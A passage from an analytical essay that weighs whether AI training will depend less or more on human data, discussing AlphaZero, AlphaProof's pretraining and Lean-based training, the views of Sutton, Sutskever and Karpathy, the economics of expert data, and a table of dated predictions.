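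Staying close to human text wouldn't guarantee good behaviour either. As another critic points out, that text includes the thoughts of sociopaths and stories about aliens written to be strange, and training by reward could combine and exaggerate any of these.

### Whether new discoveries use human concepts

If training by reward made models think in inhuman ways, their discoveries might show it. In 2026, an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, the mathematician Paul Erdős's claim about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. According to Byrnes, mathematicians with the right background could understand the result quickly, and others could learn that background from existing textbooks. By comparison, someone who knew only school arithmetic would need years to follow modern number theory. He concludes that the model added a step to human mathematics, whereas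 AlphaZero built a separate body of ideas when it learned chess without human games.

Even if each line of a proof is conventional, the model could have found it by a route no person would take. Byrnes notes that some other results, such as one on the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials, came without the model's reasoning, and mathematicians are still puzzled about how it reached them.

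Checking a proof by computer wouldn't show whether its ideas are human either. Lean, a language for writing proofs, lets software check every step, but the software will accept a correct proof that nobody understands. To find out, mathematicians would have to read the proof and see whether they can explain it with ideas they already have.

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn ideas that a machine developed without learning from people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with choosing one line of play over another. They kept the patterns that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games and that another network could learn from example positions. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried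 new positions, on which all four did better than on the first set.

Only four grandmasters took part, and they may have improved partly through practice. Still, the result suggests that people can learn some ideas that no person taught the machine. The experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's chess is beyond human understanding, because the researchers had already discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn.

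## Arguments that reliance will fall and arguments that it will rise

AlphaZero learned chess without studying any human games, and David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI systems to learn most other subjects in a similar way. Many of their critics agree that models will learn more from their own attempts, but think this will make human data more valuable, at least for a while.

### The argument from experience

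Silver and Sutton argue that AI agents' own experience will become the main source of improvement and will eventually far exceed human data in quantity. If they are right, progress will depend less on human data. They give three reasons. Developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. That data doesn't contain new theorems or inventions, because nobody has thought of them yet. And an agent's own experience becomes more useful as the agent improves, because a stronger agent can attempt harder tasks.

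Silver and Sutton would also replace most human ratings with measured results, such as a new material's strength or a language student's exam marks. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, an agent can't learn to propose good experiments that the expert underrates. Some human feedback would remain. If a user asked an agent to improve her fitness, a neural network could combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. It could change the combination if she was dissatisfied, so a small amount of her feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

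But heart rates, exam marks and complaints are also data from people. A fitness agent with a million users might stop imitating trainers and still depend on people for nearly everything it learned. Silver and Sutton accept that experience and human data aren't exact opposites. They note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience. Their argument is stronger for a materials laboratory, where instruments supply the reward. This experience can be slow to gather, though, and they acknowledge that no agent can finish a drug trial overnight.

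Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also expects larger text collections to matter less. In a December 2024 talk, he said pretraining in its current form would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. In November 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow. He thought making models another hundred times larger would help but wouldn't transform them.

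His argument is about gains from adding more text. Developers have also made large gains by choosing better among existing pages, and they can do more of that even if the supply of text is fixed.

### What people contributed to AlphaProof

Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes computer-checkable proofs in Lean. They say it started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, it solved three of the six problems. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

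Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that people contributed much more than those proofs. DeepMind first pretrained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 50 passes through 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text. It then trained the network to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.

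AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, and few existed in Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and DeepMind used them to train a version of its Gemini model to do the same. This model turned about a million human-written problems into 80 million formal ones by producing many versions of each. The translation took about 100,000 days of computing on a single chip, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof then spent learning to solve the problems.

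In that last stage, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and trained on the attempts that Lean accepted. Even then, a tenth of every training batch came from the human proofs in Mathlib. The translations didn't have to be accurate, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. So the human-written problems served partly as starting points, much like the textbook pages SPADE used to design its games.

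AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can drive gains, because it kept improving on unfamiliar problems during reinforcement learning while the stock of human proofs stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence that human data is replaceable, since Hubert and colleagues call the pretraining "an essential foundation" for what followed and report no version without it. Both Olympiad problems it failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Hubert and colleagues also point out that contest problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to invent new ones and judge which are interesting.

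### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a more general argument from history. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Researchers can get faster results by building in their own knowledge of a subject, but over 70 years of AI research, general methods that used more computing outperformed this approach by a large margin. Sutton therefore expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models. If they did, human data would be replaceable as well as less important for gains.

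Language models are an awkward case for this argument because they use enormous amounts of both computing and human knowledge. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says they are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Training on internet data let developers use far more computing than before, but what people have put on the internet now limits the models. Sutton and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

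In his September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked why such an agent couldn't start as a language model. He argued that imitation would give it reasonable first guesses, so it would get some answers right and could then improve through experience. He added that models of this kind had by then won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, a better result than AlphaProof's.

Sutton replied that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent can learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world only by trying them. He agreed that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily harmful, but said that in practice it always has been. His explanation, which he called speculation, was that researchers become attached to that knowledge. He also said that a pattern from the past 70 years doesn't have to hold for the next 70.

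Patel's proposal largely stands despite that concession. AlphaGo Zero is evidence for Sutton's view, since it surpassed a network that had learned from human games. But the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does, and even random play always produced a winner, which gave AlphaGo Zero a result to learn from. A model that began by typing random characters into an office's email system would have neither advantage.

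More specifically, Sutton objects that a language model can't learn on the job because its parameters don't change while people use it. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* answers that a system can keep learning even if the language model inside it doesn't. For example, it could keep notes on each client and read them before its next task. Whether notes can replace changes to the model probably depends on the job. They may be enough for remembering a client's preferences, but perhaps not for skills that people learn through practice, such as playing the violin.

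### Imitation as a starting point

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that Sutton's comparison with animals leaves out evolution. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so it doesn't start from nothing. In an essay of October 2025 that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A network with billions of parameters needs many detailed corrections before it can do anything useful, and documents from the internet can supply them. Training then switches to reinforcement learning. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy describes the resulting models as ghosts rather than animals, but would like to make them more animal-like over time.

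Steven Byrnes also stresses imitation, but he rejects the comparison between evolution and pretraining. He thinks evolution was closer to choosing a network's design and reward function than to giving it knowledge. The case for pretraining doesn't depend on this analogy, because Shen and colleagues found that chess models learned faster from reward after training on more human games.

Some people go further and argue that reliance on human data will rise. They reason that reward can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes, so a laboratory that spends more on reinforcement learning also gains more from giving the model better examples to imitate first. Karpathy claims only that models need a starting point, which could be true even if laboratories used the same one for years.

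Sutton expects developers to do something like that. He told Sequoia Capital that once an agent has learned a lot, they can copy it and let the copy keep learning, instead of training each new system on the internet again. Developers could then need almost no new human text. If the original agent began as a language model, however, much of the information in its copies would still have come from people. Current models can also write some of their own preparatory examples, as Llama did in school mathematics.

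### Work that no program can check

The other arguments for rising reliance concern what happens after pretraining. Much valuable work is impossible for a program to score, so people have to judge it or teach a model to judge it. As laboratories move from mathematics into medicine and law, they will probably depend more on people to make further improvements to their models.

Companies that sell experts' time, such as Mercor and Invisible Technologies, find this argument convincing, and it favours their business. Khurram Javed has the opposite commercial interest, because Oak Lab wants to take people out of the process, but he describes current methods in much the same way. He asks who would produce the laboratories' synthetic data if all their engineers went on holiday. A laboratory that wanted to train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, would first have to find experts who knew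 what good training data for it looked like.

The best evidence against this argument is J-Zero, which improved its own judge without new human preferences. But that judge had already learned from some human preferences, and it was never used to decide whether a patient should go to hospital.

Systems that work with people also need to predict them. No rule determines which explanation a particular pupil will understand, so a tutoring system has to learn this from pupils. Sutton makes a similar point against synthetic data, which he calls "a big mistake". He said that while talking to investors, he cares about what is going on in their minds, which he can't learn from any simulation. The Diplomacy agents also support this argument, since those that practised only with themselves couldn't then cooperate with people.

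The amount of human data needed might still be small, since the self-taught driver improved with only half an hour of recordings. But a tutor may need more, because drivers share a few conventions and new pupils keep bringing different misunderstandings. Sutton would have the tutor learn directly from its pupils, so it would depend less on datasets but just as much on information from people.

Finally, each new field may need its own experts to supply data. The most prominent supporters of this view, including Scale AI's Chetan Rane, also sell data. Beren Millidge, who is not known to sell data, also describes collecting it field by field as part of the industry's plan. But the rest of that plan is for models to learn to explore unfamiliar problems themselves, and if they do, many of the experts will be unnecessary.

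Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. Sutton concludes that laboratories should stop trying to do so and let agents learn where they work, though a data company might use the same hypothesis to argue for hiring experts in thousands of fields. When an interviewer objected that new self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulators and to correct them each time a real road turned out to be different.

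### When cheaper computing makes experts more valuable

Computing and human data can work together or replace each other. An invented example shows how much this matters.

Cheaper computing could lead laboratories to spend more on human data. Suppose a laboratory is training a model to give medical advice. For each practice task, it pays a doctor $1,000 to write a rubric and spends $2,400 on computing for the model's attempts. If the training from one task is worth $4,000 to the laboratory, it would pay up to $1,600 for the rubric. If computing became ten times cheaper, the attempts would cost $240, and the laboratory would pay up to $3,760. At $1,000 per rubric, a budget of $3.4 million would also cover about 2,740 tasks instead of 1,000, and the doctors would earn $2.74 million instead of $1 million. This assumes that the extra tasks are as useful as the earlier ones.

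Suppose the laboratory also needs algebra problems, and a program can generate and check one as good as an expert's. If each problem takes $1,500 of computing, the laboratory will hire an expert who charges $1,000 instead. After the same tenfold fall in the price of computing, the program's problem costs $150, and the laboratory won't pay an expert more than that.

Economists call the rubrics and the computing complements, and the two sources of algebra problems substitutes. If a model's ability Y depends on the amounts of human data H and computing C, the two are complements when

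∂²Y / ∂H∂C > 0

which means that more computing raises the benefit of an extra piece of human data. They are substitutes when this quantity is negative. Medical advice would become more like algebra if models learned to write rubrics as well as doctors do.

AlphaProof used computing both to get more training from each human problem and to generate similar problems that people would otherwise have had to write. It turned each human problem into about 80 formal ones. For each of the hardest Olympiad problems, it also generated hundreds of thousands of variants and practised on them. This raised its success rate on past Olympiad problems from 43.7 per cent with a long search to 58.3 per cent. The variants still depended partly on people, since the model that wrote most of them worked from a collection of 791 examples.

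### Predictions with dates

Few people on either side have made predictions that could turn out to be clearly wrong. These come closest, though not all of them are directly about human data:

| Prediction | Due | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will use up high-quality text (Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) | 2024 | Wrong. They later raised their estimate of usable text about thirtyfold. |
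| One training run will use the whole effective stock of text (the same researchers, 2024) | 2028, or between 2026 and 2032 | Open. The largest published training set is about an eighth of it. |
| An age of research will follow the age of scaling (Sutskever) | From 2026, give or take a few years | Unclear. Published training sets stopped growing in 2026, but chips were also scarce. |
| Spending on data for AI will reach almost $6.5 billion a year (Gartner) | 2027 | Open. Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. |
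| This will be the decade of agents, not the year of agents (Karpathy, to Patel) | About 2035 | Open. |

Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that an "era of experience", in which AI learns mainly from its own interactions, was imminent, but they gave no deadline. Eighteen months later, how far training has shifted that way depends on the measure. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of Scale AI's training work but only a tiny share of Olmo 3's training tokens.

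One testable prediction is that, by the end of 2028, a leading general-purpose model will have trained on more tokens from its own attempts than from human text. Outsiders could check this only if the developer published both numbers. To test the claim that reliance will rise, researchers could track spending on experts in one field for several years after models first match them. If laboratories kept buying new work from mathematicians at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against the idea that experts are a temporary cost.
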